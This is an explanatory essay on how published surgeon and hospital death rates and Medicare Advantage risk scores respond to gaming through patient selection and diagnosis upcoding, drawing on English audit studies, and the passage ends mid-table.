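England began publishing death rates for individual bowel cancer surgeons in 2013, more than twenty years after New York did so for heart surgeons. Many expected surgeons to refuse high-risk patients, as in New York. In a survey of 293 of the bowel cancer surgeons, almost all worried that colleagues might avoid operating on such patients. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) examined 111,431 patients and found no sign of this. The study is the strongest evidence that adjusted results can be published without surgeons avoiding difficult cases, largely because it could count the patients who never had an operation.

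### Ninety-day deaths after planned surgery

In December 2012 NHS England, which oversees the country's National Health Service, asked surgical specialties to report results for every consultant (a fully trained senior doctor). *Surgeon specific outcomes* (2013), by the Association of Coloproctology of Great Britain and Ireland (ACPGBI), the bowel surgeons' professional body, reports that surgeons learned of the demand in February 2013 and had four months to meet it. The National Bowel Cancer Audit, which held the data, lacked a surgeon's registration number for 30% of its cases.

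For each surgeon, the association published the number of planned operations to remove a bowel cancer and the adjusted share of those patients who died of any cause within 90 days. It gave no individual rate for surgeons with fewer than ten such operations. A logistic regression adjusts the death rate for nine factors: age, sex, how the patient came into hospital, the site of the tumour, three measures of how far the cancer has grown or spread, other illnesses, and the ASA grade, a rating of general health from 1 (fit) to 5 (close to death).

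The published death rates exclude urgent and emergency operations. A patient whose bowel suddenly blocks or bursts is far more likely to die than one whose surgery is planned, and the surgeon has little time to prepare. But like the shock label in New York, this exclusion could be gamed, because a hospital could keep a planned operation out of the count by recording it as urgent.

### A register of everyone diagnosed

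NHS trusts, which run English hospitals, must report every new bowel cancer patient to the audit, whether or not anyone operates. Researchers therefore know the eligible population, including patients whom surgeons turn away. Data on patients' other illnesses come from hospital admission records, and data on deaths come from national death records, so surgeons have little chance to alter this information.

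Such a register took years to build. The audit was voluntary at first and reached only 30% of eligible patients, according to *Thirty years of the Association of Coloproctology of Great Britain and Ireland*. By the time of the study it included 92% of the bowel cancer patients admitted to English hospitals. The missing 8% would matter if hospitals were more likely to leave out people they had not treated. ACPGBI (2016) announced that it would publish each trust's completeness of registration and the share of its patients who had their cancer removed, which would make it easier to spot a trust that began refusing patients or failing to register them.

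### Looking for refusals

Vallance and colleagues studied patients diagnosed between April 2011 and March 2015, comparing those from before and after 28 June 2013, which they used as the start of surgeon-level reporting.

| | Before | After | What gaming would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed patients who had the cancer removed | 63.3% | 63.2% | Lowered it, if surgeons refused patients |
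| Predicted 90-day death rate, planned surgery | 2.7% | 2.7% | Lowered it through refusals, raised it through upcoding |
| Planned patients with ASA grade 3 or worse | 28.0% | 27.0% | Raised it through upcoding |
| Operations recorded as urgent or emergency | 15.5% | 15.6% | Raised it, if surgeons relabelled planned cases |
| Actual 90-day death rate, planned surgery | 2.8% | 2.1% | Lowered it |
| Actual 90-day death rate, urgent and emergency surgery | 15.3% | 15.6% | Moved it either way, depending on who was relabelled |

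The steady share of patients operated on does not by itself rule out avoidance, because surgeons could refuse sick patients and operate on more healthy ones instead, as seems to have happened in New York and Pennsylvania. That would have lowered the average predicted risk of patients who had planned surgery, provided their illnesses were recorded, but the average did not change.

The researchers also checked for less obvious kinds of caution. Surgeons can send difficult patients elsewhere, but the share of patients treated at a different trust from the one that diagnosed them fell slightly, from 5.9% to 5.4%. In rectal cancer, surgeons can cut out only the tumour, a smaller procedure that doesn't count towards the score. The share of patients who had this went from 6.8% to 7.0%, well within chance. Surgeons can also avoid the risk of a fatal leak by not rejoining the bowel. The share of patients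 whose bowel wasn't rejoined rose from 33.4% to 34.7%, the one result that leans towards caution, though chance could also explain it.

The share of planned operations that were on patients whose cancer had spread to other organs fell from 9.6% to 7.2%. Vallance and colleagues attribute the fall to changing medical practice, because operations on such patients had also become rarer in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. The comparison is also uncertain because hospitals switched to a different way of recording spread in 2013, and the share of patients with no entry rose from 3% to 11%.

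### Looking for altered records

The ASA grade is the only one of the nine adjusters that depends much on opinion, so it is the obvious one to inflate, but the grades got slightly better after publication. The association had recommended that the anaesthetist, rather than the surgeon, set the grade before the operation. Audit staff enter the data, and individual surgeons have no right to edit it. The researchers also checked whether hospitals had changed earlier patients' entries once the scores came out, and found no difference in the grades or in the number of planned operations.

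The share of patients recorded as having at least one other serious illness did rise, from 29.8% to 32.5%. These entries come from general hospital admission records, so surgeons are unlikely to have inflated them to improve their scores. The rise still increases predicted risk, while the fall in patients with advanced cancer lowers it. Predicted risk could therefore have stayed at 2.7% even if patients were slightly healthier, because their illnesses were recorded slightly more fully.

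Most of the surgical data became more complete. The share of patients having planned surgery with no ASA grade recorded fell from 6.4% to 4.7%, and missing entries for tumour depth fell by more than half. More complete records may have made New York's adjusted death rates look better than they were, but they should make much less difference here, because the English analysts estimate each missing value from the patient's other data. The association evidently thought surgeons could still gain by completing the data selectively, as its 2016 notice told those whom the audit had flagged as possible outliers to complete the risk data for every patient, "not just those who have died".

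Relabelling planned operations as urgent would have raised the share of urgent and emergency operations. It would also have changed the death rate among them, lowering it if the relabelled patients were ordinary planned cases and raising it if they were relabelled after they had died. Neither figure changed by more than would be expected by chance.

### Fewer deaths after planned operations

Before publication, 952 of 33,638 patients having planned surgery died within 90 days, compared with 552 of 25,905 afterwards. At the earlier rate, about 180 more patients in the second group would have died. Death rates were already falling, but they fell faster after June 2013, and chance would not easily explain the change. Death rates did not improve among emergency patients.

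Gaming could explain only part of the drop in the death rate. If hospitals had moved 180 patients who died into the emergency group, that group's death rate would have jumped to about 18%. Refusals are harder to rule out, because even with this many patients, the share operated on could fall by up to about 0.7 percentage points, or some 325 people, without anyone noticing. If those people's recorded risk of death was average but their true risk was 20%, refusing them would explain about a third of the drop. Their true risk would have to be nearly 60% to explain all of it.

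Vallance and colleagues suggest that whole teams took more care once results were public, with exercise tests before surgery, more use of high-dependency beds and closer attention from consultants afterwards. These steps take time to arrange, which would fit the lack of improvement among emergencies, but the study did not measure any of them. Training may also have suffered, since junior surgeons have complained that they get fewer chances to operate on patients whose outcomes count towards the published figures.

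The study is observational and makes a single before-and-after comparison, with no comparison region where results went unpublished. Anything else that changed in mid-2013 could have caused the fall in deaths. The two periods are also not cleanly separated, because surgeons knew in February that publication was coming, the association's *Outcome Data* page dates the first release to September, and death rates for whole trusts had been public since 2010. Surgeons who had already become cautious because of the trust figures would look cautious in both periods. The researchers acknowledge that the quality of the data changed over time, and the second period covers only 21 months. Three of the eight researchers have held office in the association that published the scores, which is a reason to want a replication.

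### Heart and aneurysm surgery

A study of English heart surgery found similar results, though its data were weaker. In *Has the publication of cardiac surgery outcome data been associated with changes*, Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues (2007) studied 25,730 bypass patients at all four NHS heart surgery centres in northwest England from 1997 to 2005. Between the four years before April 2001 and the four years after, the share of high-risk patients rose from 14.1% to 16.8%, and the share at very high risk stayed about the same. Between the first year and the last, the actual death rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8%, while the predicted rate rose from 3.0% to 3.5%.

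Like the early New York studies, these figures cover only patients who had surgery, so they leave out anyone surgeons turned away. Bridgewater and colleagues concede that surgeons may have accepted the best of a growing number of high-risk referrals. Two serious risk factors, a badly weakened heart and an earlier bypass, became rarer among these patients. Cardiologists were also treating more people with stents instead, which changed the mix of patients reaching surgeons for reasons unrelated to publication. The study provides little evidence about the effect of naming individual surgeons, because hospital results came out in 2001 but surgeons' own results appeared only in March 2005, the last month of the data.

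A later study of surgeon reporting, *Reporting individual surgeon outcomes does not lead to risk aversion* (Saratzis, Thatcher and colleagues, 2017), did count some refusals. It followed patients referred to one hospital for planned repair of an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the main artery. The share offered the operation rose from 74% in 2009–2010 to 81% in 2013–2014, and the patients offered it did not become younger or fitter. The study covers only one hospital, but it rightly bases these percentages on the patients referred, not just those who had surgery.

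In a survey by the heart surgeon Samer Nashef, however, 30% of 115 specialists said they had recommended non-surgical treatment to high-risk patients to avoid a poor rating (Knapton, 2016, *One in Three Heart Surgeons Refuse Difficult Operations*). The Society for Cardiothoracic Surgery (SCTS) replied in its *Statement on survey of Cardiothoracic surgeons* that the group was small and self-selecting. Across 25 studies, Williams, Modgil and colleagues (2018) found in *The effect of consultant outcome publication on surgeon behaviour* that signs of avoidance came mostly from surveys, and contrary findings from regional and national databases. Both can be right if surgeons turn away some patients each year, but too few to shift a national average.

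### Why England might differ from New York and Pennsylvania

No study has tested why the English and American results differ, but the most obvious plausible explanation is how surgeons are paid. American surgeons compete for patients, so a bad score can lose them business, whereas NHS consultants draw a salary for their NHS work. Nobody has compared surgeons under the two kinds of pay while scoring them the same way.

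The risk of a bad score was also small for bowel surgeons. The results published in 2015 covered 784 surgeons and just under 60,000 patients over four years, or about 75 patients and two expected deaths per surgeon. No surgeon was an outlier that year, and only two of 801 were in ACPGBI's *Clinical Outcome Publication 2017* (2017). An average surgeon with 75 patients would have four or more deaths, at least double the expected number, about one time in six, so the scheme can rarely tell a poor surgeon from an unlucky one. Vallance and colleagues worry that this creates false complacency. The low risk of a bad score may also be why few surgeons felt threatened enough to refuse anyone. This explanation works less well for heart surgeons. According to SCTS's *Unit and Outcome Data*, a confirmed "alert" leads to a review of a surgeon's whole practice. In 2015, 14 of 282 surgeons crossed the alert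 threshold, compared with about seven expected by chance alone.

Differences in referral and in the disease itself may also help explain the lack of signs of avoidance, though both explanations are conjecture. In England a committee of surgeons, cancer doctors, radiologists and nurses discusses each bowel cancer patient, so a surgeon who wants to refuse has to do it in front of colleagues. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) lists shared decisions of this kind among the remedies for avoidance, along with reporting results by diagnosis instead of by operation. Surgery is also the main hope of a cure for most bowel cancers, whereas a cardiologist can often offer angioplasty to someone whom a bypass surgeon declines.

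The association added resection rates to its surgeon reports only in 2016, so they cannot explain why there were no signs of avoidance from 2013 to 2015, though they could still protect patients later. In 2019 the association limited the measure to potentially curable patients. This excludes many people for whom surgery would be pointless, so unjustified refusals are easier to see.

England nonetheless no longer publishes scores for named bowel cancer or heart surgeons. The National Bowel Cancer Audit (2023) reports that it suspended them because of the COVID-19 pandemic and now sends each surgeon's results privately to the trust. The audit's latest public dashboard, which the association announced in October 2025, gives results by provider. The heart surgeons' society has also moved to publishing results for whole units. Even before that, it let two consultants operate together on a high-risk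 patient and have the result count only for the unit, so that surgeons would not refuse to operate for fear of harming their own scores.

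## Hospital death ratios in England: when the hospital records the difficulty

Surgeons in the bowel cancer audit had little control over the data that set their expected deaths, but English hospitals have much more. From 2001 the company Dr Foster Intelligence published a yearly death ratio for each hospital trust, and the trusts' own staff recorded most of the information that the ratio adjusted for. Hospitals can't easily refuse emergency patients, so the dispute has mostly been about records rather than refused patients.

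### How the ratio is calculated

The hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) is a hospital's observed deaths divided by its expected deaths, multiplied by 100, so the national average is 100. Brian Jarman of Imperial College London led the team that first calculated these ratios for English hospitals, in 1999. Imperial's Dr Foster Unit, funded mostly by the company Dr Foster, refined the method. According to *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Bottle, Jarman and Aylin, 2011), analysts fit a separate logistic regression to each of the 56 diagnosis groups that together account for 80% of deaths in hospital. They count only deaths that occur in hospital.

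The adjusters include age, sex, how poor the patient's home area is, the main diagnosis, whether the patient came in as an emergency, and the number of emergency admissions in the previous year. They also include an allowance for palliative care, which is care to relieve symptoms when a cure is no longer likely, and the Charlson index, a score from 0 to 6 for the patient's other illnesses. A patient's age, sex and address are the same at any hospital, but the other adjusters depend on what the hospital does and records. Clerks called clinical coders turn doctors' notes into diagnosis codes. According to *The coding maze*, an article by the journalist Nigel Hawkes for Straight Statistics, hospitals recorded an average of about four codes per patient in June 2009, but some recorded fewer than three and others more than five.

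Suppose that 100 patients die at a hospital where the model expects 80 deaths. The ratio is 100 / 80 × 100 = 125. The hospital then reviews its coding and changes the recorded diagnosis of 100 patients from chest infection to septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood. If their predicted risk of death rises from 13% to 33%, expected deaths rise by 20, and the ratio becomes 100 / 100 × 100 = 100. The hospital now looks average, although the number of deaths hasn't changed. To reach the same ratio through better care, it would have had to prevent 20 deaths.

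The analysts recalculate the predictions every year from national data, so a hospital's score depends on how fully it records illness compared with other hospitals. If every hospital added codes at the same rate, each code would predict a lower risk and no hospital would gain. If a hospital leaves its coding alone while others add codes, its ratio will rise, so even an honest manager has a reason to hire coders. Basildon and Thurrock, the trust with the worst ratio in Dr Foster's 2009 guide, hired coders.

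### Palliative care codes in the West Midlands

In 2011 Jarman gave evidence to the public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire, a trust where the regulator had found care so poor that patients had died unnecessarily. He said that Mid Staffordshire and two other trusts in the West Midlands had sharply increased their use of the palliative care code between the first and third quarters of 2008. The trade magazine HSJ reported that by the end of that period Mid Staffordshire was coding about 30% of patients as palliative, George Eliot Hospital almost 40%, and Walsall 78%. These are probably percentages of the patients who died, not of everyone admitted, because *Palliative Care in the HSMR Discussion* (2022), by Telstra Health UK, which took over Dr Foster's work, gives 5.7% as the highest recent share of all hospital stays coded as palliative.

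Jarman told the inquiry that the trusts were in effect "removing deaths" from their record, because each palliative code raised the number of expected deaths. His main evidence was the timing. New rules had allowed hospitals to use the code for patients with incurable conditions, which in his view could include diabetes and rheumatoid arthritis. The three trusts changed their coding only a year later, when the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, began to investigate Mid Staffordshire. He suspected a "concerted effort" in the region. The regional health authority, NHS West Midlands, declined to say whether it had encouraged the change.

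Heavy use of the code can be correct. Where there are few hospices, more people go to hospital to die, and a hospital shouldn't look dangerous for admitting them. Use of the code was also rising across England, from under 400 deaths a month in 2004 to 1,800 a month in 2009. But even correct use can make a hospital seem to have improved when its care hasn't. Walsall's ratio fell by more than 30% in three years, and its medical director, Mike Browne, told Hawkes that palliative coding had produced about a third of the fall.

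### Septicaemia in Bolton

The Royal Bolton Hospital's ratio was 24% above the national average in both 2003–04 and 2008–09, despite real improvements in treating broken hips and sepsis. In early 2010, according to the trade website Digital Health, the hospital began to review the notes of patients who had died, and within a year the number of patients it recorded as having septicaemia rose from 150 a year to 850. About a third of septicaemia patients die nationally, so the hospital's expected deaths rose and its ratio fell. The hospital pointed out that its raw death rate had fallen too, but raw rates had fallen by as much in the rest of the NHS.

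Nobody has published how much of the improvement came from the codes. As a rough guide, if the extra 700 patients would otherwise have had a predicted risk of 20%, the new diagnosis added about 90 expected deaths a year. At a trust with 1,675 deaths, the median for English general trusts in 2009–10, that would lower a ratio of 100 to about 95.

Dr Foster's analysts noticed the odd figures in late 2012. An audit of case notes then found that Bolton's coding didn't follow national rules, and an investigation concluded that nobody had meant to distort the death rate. The hospital had involved doctors in coding decisions. Doctors often call a patient with a severe chest infection "septic", but the coding rules don't allow septicaemia as the main diagnosis when the infection is in a particular organ.

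### Gaming and honest correction

If a hospital's death ratio falls because it records more illness, it may have been under-recording before or may be over-recording now. In this invented example, the first trust had missed some of its patients' illnesses and the second had not.

| | Trust that corrects its records | Trust that inflates its records |
|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths | 100 | 100 |
| Expected deaths with accurate records | 100 | 80 |
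| Expected deaths as first recorded | 80 | 80 |
| Expected deaths after the recording drive | 100 | 100 |
| Published ratio, before and after | 125, then 100 | 125, then 100 |
| Ratio with accurate records | 100 | 125 |

The published ratio uses only the recorded figures for observed and expected deaths, which are identical for both trusts, so someone has to reread a sample of the notes to tell the trusts apart. Even that would not reveal anyone's motive. Bolton's codes were wrong, apparently by honest mistake, while a trust could apply a loose rule correctly but solely to improve its score. Accurate corrections can also mislead if a hospital searches for missed illnesses only in the notes of patients who died, because this raises expected deaths for them but leaves survivors' equally incomplete records uncorrected.

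Mid Staffordshire probably had both bad records and bad care. In April 2007 Dr Foster published its ratio for 2005–06, which was 127. The regulator later criticised the trust for putting much of its effort into finding out whether poor recording explained the figure. The ratio had already begun to fall from a peak of 138 in early 2006. Bottle and colleagues charted observed and expected deaths separately. Until early 2008 the raw death rate rose slightly, and the ratio fell because expected deaths rose. The average score for other illnesses went from 2.8 in 2006–07 to 4.7 in 2008–09, which they attribute mostly to coding because such a change in the patients is unlikely. After the regulator arrived in March 2008, observed deaths also fell steeply. They think that fall was too large and too quick to come from better care alone, and they mention changes in whom the hospital admitted or discharged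 as another possible cause.

*Patient coding and the ratings game* (Hawkes, 2010) reports that Dr Foster's 2009 guide placed Mid Staffordshire ninth in England for safety and among the five most improved trusts, at about the time regulators were calling it "appalling". Its death ratio for broken hips was 19.87, which would mean that patients there died at a fifth of the national rate. The trust confirmed the figure and attributed it to "substantially improved coding procedures".

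### Two fallacies

Statisticians who criticise these ratios distinguish two mistakes. In *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, Lilford and Pronovost (2010) describe one of them, the case-mix adjustment fallacy, as attributing any difference that remains after adjustment to the quality of care. Suppose that two equally good hospitals each admit 1,000 stroke patients. A mild stroke carries a 10% risk of death and a severe one 40%, but the records say only "stroke". The first hospital has 200 severe cases and 160 deaths, and the second has 400 severe cases and 220 deaths. The model predicts the average, 190 deaths, for each. The ratios are therefore 84 and 116, which makes the first hospital's care look better than average and the second's look worse. Unmeasured difficulty causes the gap, as it did with the heart surgeons, but here it arises without anyone selecting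 patients.

The constant risk fallacy is to assume that a recorded patient feature carries the same risk at every hospital. The model uses one national average risk for each feature, so if the true risk differs at some hospitals, adjusting for that feature can make a comparison worse than leaving the figures unadjusted. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) gives an example of two invented hospitals with identical patients, identical care and 1,500 deaths each. Hospital A records every patient's other illnesses correctly, but Hospital B misses some, which gives many of its sick patients too low a score.

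| Score for other illnesses | Predicted risk of death | Patients as recorded at A | Patients as recorded at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1,000 | 2,283 |
| 1 | 4% | 1,000 | 1,483 |
| 2 | 8% | 1,000 | 1,184 |
| 3 | 14% | 1,000 | 850 |
| 4 | 25% | 1,000 | 600 |
| 5 | 40% | 1,000 | 400 |
| 6 | 57% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Expected deaths | | 1,500 | 743 |
| Ratio | | 100 | 202 |

The raw figures, 1,500 deaths against 1,500, gave the right answer, and the adjustment makes B look twice as deadly as A.

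The same mistake can arise when all the records are accurate. Suppose hospitals C and D each admit 1,000 seriously ill emergency patients, of whom 100 die. C also admits 500 people with minor problems for a few hours, none of whom die, while D treats such people in its emergency department and sends them home. If C and D are the only hospitals in the model, the average risk for an emergency admission is 200 / 2,500, or 8%. C then has 120 expected deaths and a ratio of 83, while D has 80 and a ratio of 125. Forty of C's expected deaths come from the 500 people who were never in danger. The national target for waiting times in emergency departments distorted death ratios in this way, because admitting people with less serious problems helped English hospitals meet it.

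### A test in four hospitals

Mohammed and colleagues looked for the constant risk fallacy in about 286,000 admissions to four West Midlands hospitals between April 2005 and October 2007. The hospitals, which included Mid Staffordshire and George Eliot, had death ratios from 88 to about 140. The researchers started from Dr Foster's predicted risk for each patient and tested whether each adjuster's relationship with death varied between hospitals, beyond what the national model allowed for.

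Sex and poverty passed the test, and the effect of age was tiny. The score for other illnesses failed in the first two years. Each extra point was associated with 7% higher odds of death than the model predicted at George Eliot, and 8% lower odds at North Staffordshire, the hospital with the lowest ratio. Emergency admission did much worse. At all four hospitals, the odds of death for emergency patients were 38% to 355% higher than the model predicted.

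The researchers then looked for causes. North Staffordshire recorded the most codes per patient and had the highest average score for other illnesses, but its raw death rate, lengths of stay and share of emergencies did not suggest sicker patients. As all four hospitals recorded more codes, the differences in what the score meant shrank and were no longer significant by the third year, as one would expect if they came from coding. Hospitals also differed in whom they admitted. Patients who went home or died on the day they came in made up between 10% and 20% of emergency admissions, and their death rate was less than half that of other emergency patients.

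Mohammed and colleagues conclude that emergency admission and the score for other illnesses are unsafe to adjust for, and that claims linking Dr Foster's ratios to quality of care are "less than credible". They suggest spotting risky adjusters by asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. This test also identifies most of the adjusters that a hospital could game.

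The finding about emergencies may also reflect bad care, a possibility the researchers acknowledge in general terms. If a hospital treats its emergency patients badly, their odds of death will be higher than the model predicts, and its high ratio will be accurate. The largest excess, 355%, was at Mid Staffordshire in 2006–07, and the regulator found poor emergency care there a year later. No statistical test can separate bad care from odd admission practices. Four hospitals in one region are also a small sample, and NHS West Midlands, the authority responsible for the region, commissioned the study.

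The ratio's designers replied within weeks in *Monitoring mortality* (Aylin, Bottle and Jarman, 2009). They accept that poor coding affects the ratios but say that the size of the effect is what matters, and that the example of hospitals A and B is extreme and artificial. Their complaint about the example is fair, since B's records leave out about 43% of its patients' total score for other illnesses. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites a finding that dropping this score moves the ratio by more than five points at only 16% of trusts. In a comment on Hawkes's article, Jarman also argued that very few trusts would change band if the analysts ignored palliative care.

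A chart in the designers' own reply shows that a hospital recording 2.5 codes per patient would typically have a ratio 15 to 20 points higher than one recording 5.5 to 6. Coding probably matters little at most hospitals. But the hospitals most likely to change their coding suddenly are those with a bad score and an approaching visit from the regulator, and the ratio is supposed to find those hospitals. An average over all trusts would hide the effect of coding there.

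### How well the ratio finds preventable deaths

Even with perfect records, the ratio would count all deaths, and most people who die in hospital could not have been saved. Lilford and Pronovost estimate from an American study of malpractice that about one hospital death in 20 is preventable. Differences in preventable deaths are therefore hard to detect in the total.

Preventable deaths probably explain little of the variation between hospitals' adjusted death rates. Suppose that 6% of hospital deaths are preventable and that the rate of preventable deaths has a standard deviation between hospitals of 40% of its average, so that a hospital near the bad end has about four times the rate of one near the good end. Preventable deaths then add variation to total death rates with a standard deviation of about 0.06 × 40% = 2.4% of the average. Raw death rates have a standard deviation of about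 20% of their average. A good adjustment explains about four fifths of the variance, which leaves a standard deviation of about 20% × √0.2 = 8.9%. Preventable deaths can therefore account for at most (2.4 / 8.9)², or about 7%, of the remaining variance, or 8% under slightly different assumptions.

If a regulator investigated the 2.5% of hospitals with the highest ratios, no more than about 9% of them would be among the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths. The rest would be false alarms, and at least ten in eleven of the worst hospitals would be missed. The 9% could rise to 30% if 15% of deaths were preventable. The weakest input is the 40%, for which there is only indirect evidence, but it would have to be 100% to produce a 30% success rate with 6% of deaths preventable. The worst hospital in a typical group of 20 would then have more than 15 times the preventable death rate of the best, which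 is hard to believe. This definition of a false alarm is strict, though, because a hospital may deserve an inspection without being among the worst 2.5%.

Jarman's best evidence for the ratio comes from Mid Staffordshire and Basildon. Both had high ratios but good ratings from the regulator, which relied largely on what hospitals reported about themselves, and inspectors who visited found poor care at both. Lilford and Pronovost reply that inspectors who go looking for faults will usually find them, and that other hospitals might have looked as bad under the same scrutiny. Neither argument settles how often the ratio is right, because someone already had reason to look at these two hospitals. Lilford and Pronovost also mention a systematic review that found very little correlation between adjusted death rates and measured quality of care. They accept collecting death rates but object to attaching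 rewards or penalties to them, and they count a public investigation as a penalty. A hospital under that threat will do whatever removes it fastest, which may be to record its patients as sicker.

### Dropping the palliative care code

The row over Mid Staffordshire's scores led the government to commission a new measure, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), which first appeared in October 2011. In *Developing a summary hospital mortality index*, Campbell, Jacques and colleagues (2012) kept an adjuster only if it noticeably changed some hospitals' results. They ended up with the diagnosis, age, sex, type of admission and a score for other illnesses. Poverty and earlier emergency admissions predicted death, but including them moved no hospital's result by more than 5%. The SHMI covers nearly all admissions, not only those in 56 groups, and counts deaths up to 30 days after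 discharge, so a hospital can't improve its figure by sending dying patients home.

The SHMI does not adjust for palliative care. NHS England's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* explains that trusts vary too much in how they record it. Hospitals therefore cannot lower their scores by using the palliative care code more often, but those that really do look after more dying patients get no allowance for it. Suppose that trusts E and F give equally good care and each have 1,000 ordinary patients, of whom 40 die. E also admits 50 terminally ill patients, of whom 30 die, while F has a hospice nearby and admits none. With only these two trusts in the model, the ratios are as follows.

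| | Trust E | Trust F |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 70 | 40 |
| Ratio if both use the palliative code accurately | 100 | 100 |
| Ratio if F also gives the code to its 50 sickest patients, of whom 10 die | 125 | 74 |
| Ratio if the model ignores the code | 124 | 75 |

In this example, dropping the code harms E as much as F's gaming did. But the new error is preferable because it depends on where the hospices are, which an outsider can look up, and F can't increase its advantage by coding more patients. E can no longer gain from recording more palliative care, but it can gain by not admitting people who are about to die. Dropping an adjuster that hospitals can inflate therefore reduces upcoding but restores some of the incentive to select patients. The exchange is probably a good one here, because general hospitals have limited ability to turn away the dying. It would be worse in heart surgery,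 where surgeons can choose their patients.

Dr Foster's successor, Telstra Health UK, also decided to leave the palliative care code out of its ratio, but took longer to do so. In December 2022 it tested the ratio with and without the code and found that leaving it out made the predictions worse in every group of diagnoses. Among septicaemia patients, those with the code were four times as likely to die as those without it. But the share of stays with the code ranged from 0.9% at some trusts to 5.7% at others, partly because trusts with their own palliative care team found it easier to record. The company advised keeping the code because it thought removing it would penalise trusts with more dying patients. It then commissioned a review from Simon Jones, a professor of population health at New York University, who advised that the model would be fairer without the code. Telstra Health UK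 (2024) announced that its new version, HSMR+, would leave it out.

The new version also adds an index of frailty and a longer list of other illnesses. Telstra Health UK says in an article introducing the changes that together they moved nearly a third of trusts into a different performance band for 2022–23. A trust's band therefore depends considerably on the analyst's choices. Hospitals also record frailty, so the company has removed one adjuster that depends on coding habits and added another.

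Another option is to use information that hospitals can't easily influence. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* describes a model for emergency patients based on their first blood tests and on routine measurements such as pulse and blood pressure. Two laboratories should get much the same result from a patient's blood, whereas two coders might label the same unconscious patient "stroke" and "fainting". Laboratories check the accuracy of their tests regularly, and doctors use the results to treat the patient, so falsifying them would be dangerous as well as difficult. In 2011 Bottle and colleagues noted that a few laboratory results could improve the predictions. The main obstacle has been linking those results to hospital records, which they said was often still technically difficult.

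### The official indicator in 2026

The SHMI still uses both adjusters that Mohammed and colleagues called unsafe. NHS England's *SHMI admission method contextual indicators* (2026) confirms that it adjusts for whether an admission was planned, and its *SHMI depth of coding contextual indicators* (2026) confirms that it uses up to 19 diagnoses besides the main one. Campbell and colleagues had a strong reason to keep both adjusters, because together they raised the average c-statistic from 0.763 to 0.830. The SHMI sorts the score for other illnesses into only three bands, so an extra code helps the hospital only if it moves a patient into a higher band. The designers could not check for the constant risk fallacy, because their model had no term for the individual hospital.

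Since 2011 the NHS has dealt with the remaining weaknesses mainly by warning people about them. It publishes each trust's coding depth and use of palliative codes next to the SHMI, so readers can see whether an unusual result goes with unusual records. NHS England's *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* advises against ranking trusts by it and says the method is under review. Since May 2024 the calculation has left out hospices that belong to general hospital trusts, which removes the most obvious unfairness of not adjusting for palliative care.

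NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026), released in August, covers 9.3 million discharges and 282,000 deaths at 118 trusts in the year to March 2026. Eleven trusts had more deaths than expected, eight had fewer, and 99 were within the expected range. NHS England describes a high figure as a "smoke alarm" that should prompt further investigation, and says that the SHMI does not measure quality of care. Five of the eleven high trusts had also been high the year before, and seven of the eight low trusts had also been low. Such repeated results are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could result from lasting differences in coding as easily as from lasting differences in care.

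The same release warns that nine trusts had a high percentage of invalid diagnosis codes. It also describes a change much like the difference between hospitals C and D. Some trusts have begun to report patients treated and sent home on the same day in a separate emergency care dataset, which the SHMI doesn't use. Most of these patients are at low risk, so leaving them out lowers a trust's expected deaths more than its actual deaths, and its SHMI may rise even though it treats the same patients in the same way.

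## Medicare Advantage: what happens when the difficulty score is worth money

American health insurers that record more illness get more money, much as English hospitals that do so get a better death ratio. People with Medicare can stay in the traditional programme, which pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private plan through Medicare Advantage. In 2025 about 34.9 million people, 55% of those eligible, were in private plans. The government pays the insurer a sum for each member, so the insurer gains if the member's care costs less than that and loses if it costs more. Since 2004 the sum has been larger for members with a higher score, calculated from their diagnoses. This score is a complexity weight that doesn't depend on how well the member does, so Medicare Advantage shows how organisations respond to the weight itself.

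### From a diagnosis to a payment

Until 2004 the payment for a member depended mainly on the average cost of traditional Medicare in the member's county, and on age, sex, disability, low income and whether the member lived in an institution. Such personal details explained only about 1% of the variation in people's costs, according to *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, a 2014 study by Brown, Duggan and colleagues. Plans had to accept every applicant in their area at the same price. Even so, earlier research had found that people who moved into a plan cost 20% to 37% less than similar people who stayed in traditional Medicare, so the government was paying plans an average price for people who cost less than average.

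The formula adopted in 2004 sorts about 15,000 diagnosis codes into 70 disease categories. Analysts use bills from traditional Medicare to estimate how much each category adds to a person's costs in the following year. They add up the amounts for a member's categories, age and sex, and scale the total so that an average person scores 1. The payment is roughly a local base rate multiplied by the score.

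Reporting one more diagnosis can raise a plan's payment for a patient by thousands of dollars. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, gives the example of an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes. A plan would have received $8,010 for him in 2022, or $11,630 (45% more) if it had also reported vascular disease.

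Before overheads, an insurer's profit on a member is the payment, which is the expected cost of care, minus the observed cost. An insurer therefore gains by avoiding people who are sicker than their records show, as a surgeon does. The new formula explained 11% of the variation in costs, up from 1%. But Brown and colleagues cite estimates that insurers can predict at least 20% to 25% of it, so insurers can still predict some differences in cost that the formula misses.

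### Three people and two ways of paying for them

Brown and colleagues use an example to explain what can go wrong. A third of the population is healthy and costs 5 per person to look after, a third has cancer in remission and costs 6, and a third is having chemotherapy and costs 13. An insurer can't refuse anyone, but it can spend money on advertising or benefits that attract one kind of person. Attracting a healthy person costs 1, and attracting either kind of cancer patient costs 2, because low-cost cancer patients are harder to find than healthy people.

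Under a flat payment, the government pays 8 for each person, the average cost of the three. Under adjustment, it pays 5 for the healthy person. For the other two, the formula includes only the diagnosis "cancer", so the government pays 9.5 for each, the average of 6 and 13.

| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Cancer in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cost of attracting this person | 1 | 2 | 2 |
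| Flat payment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
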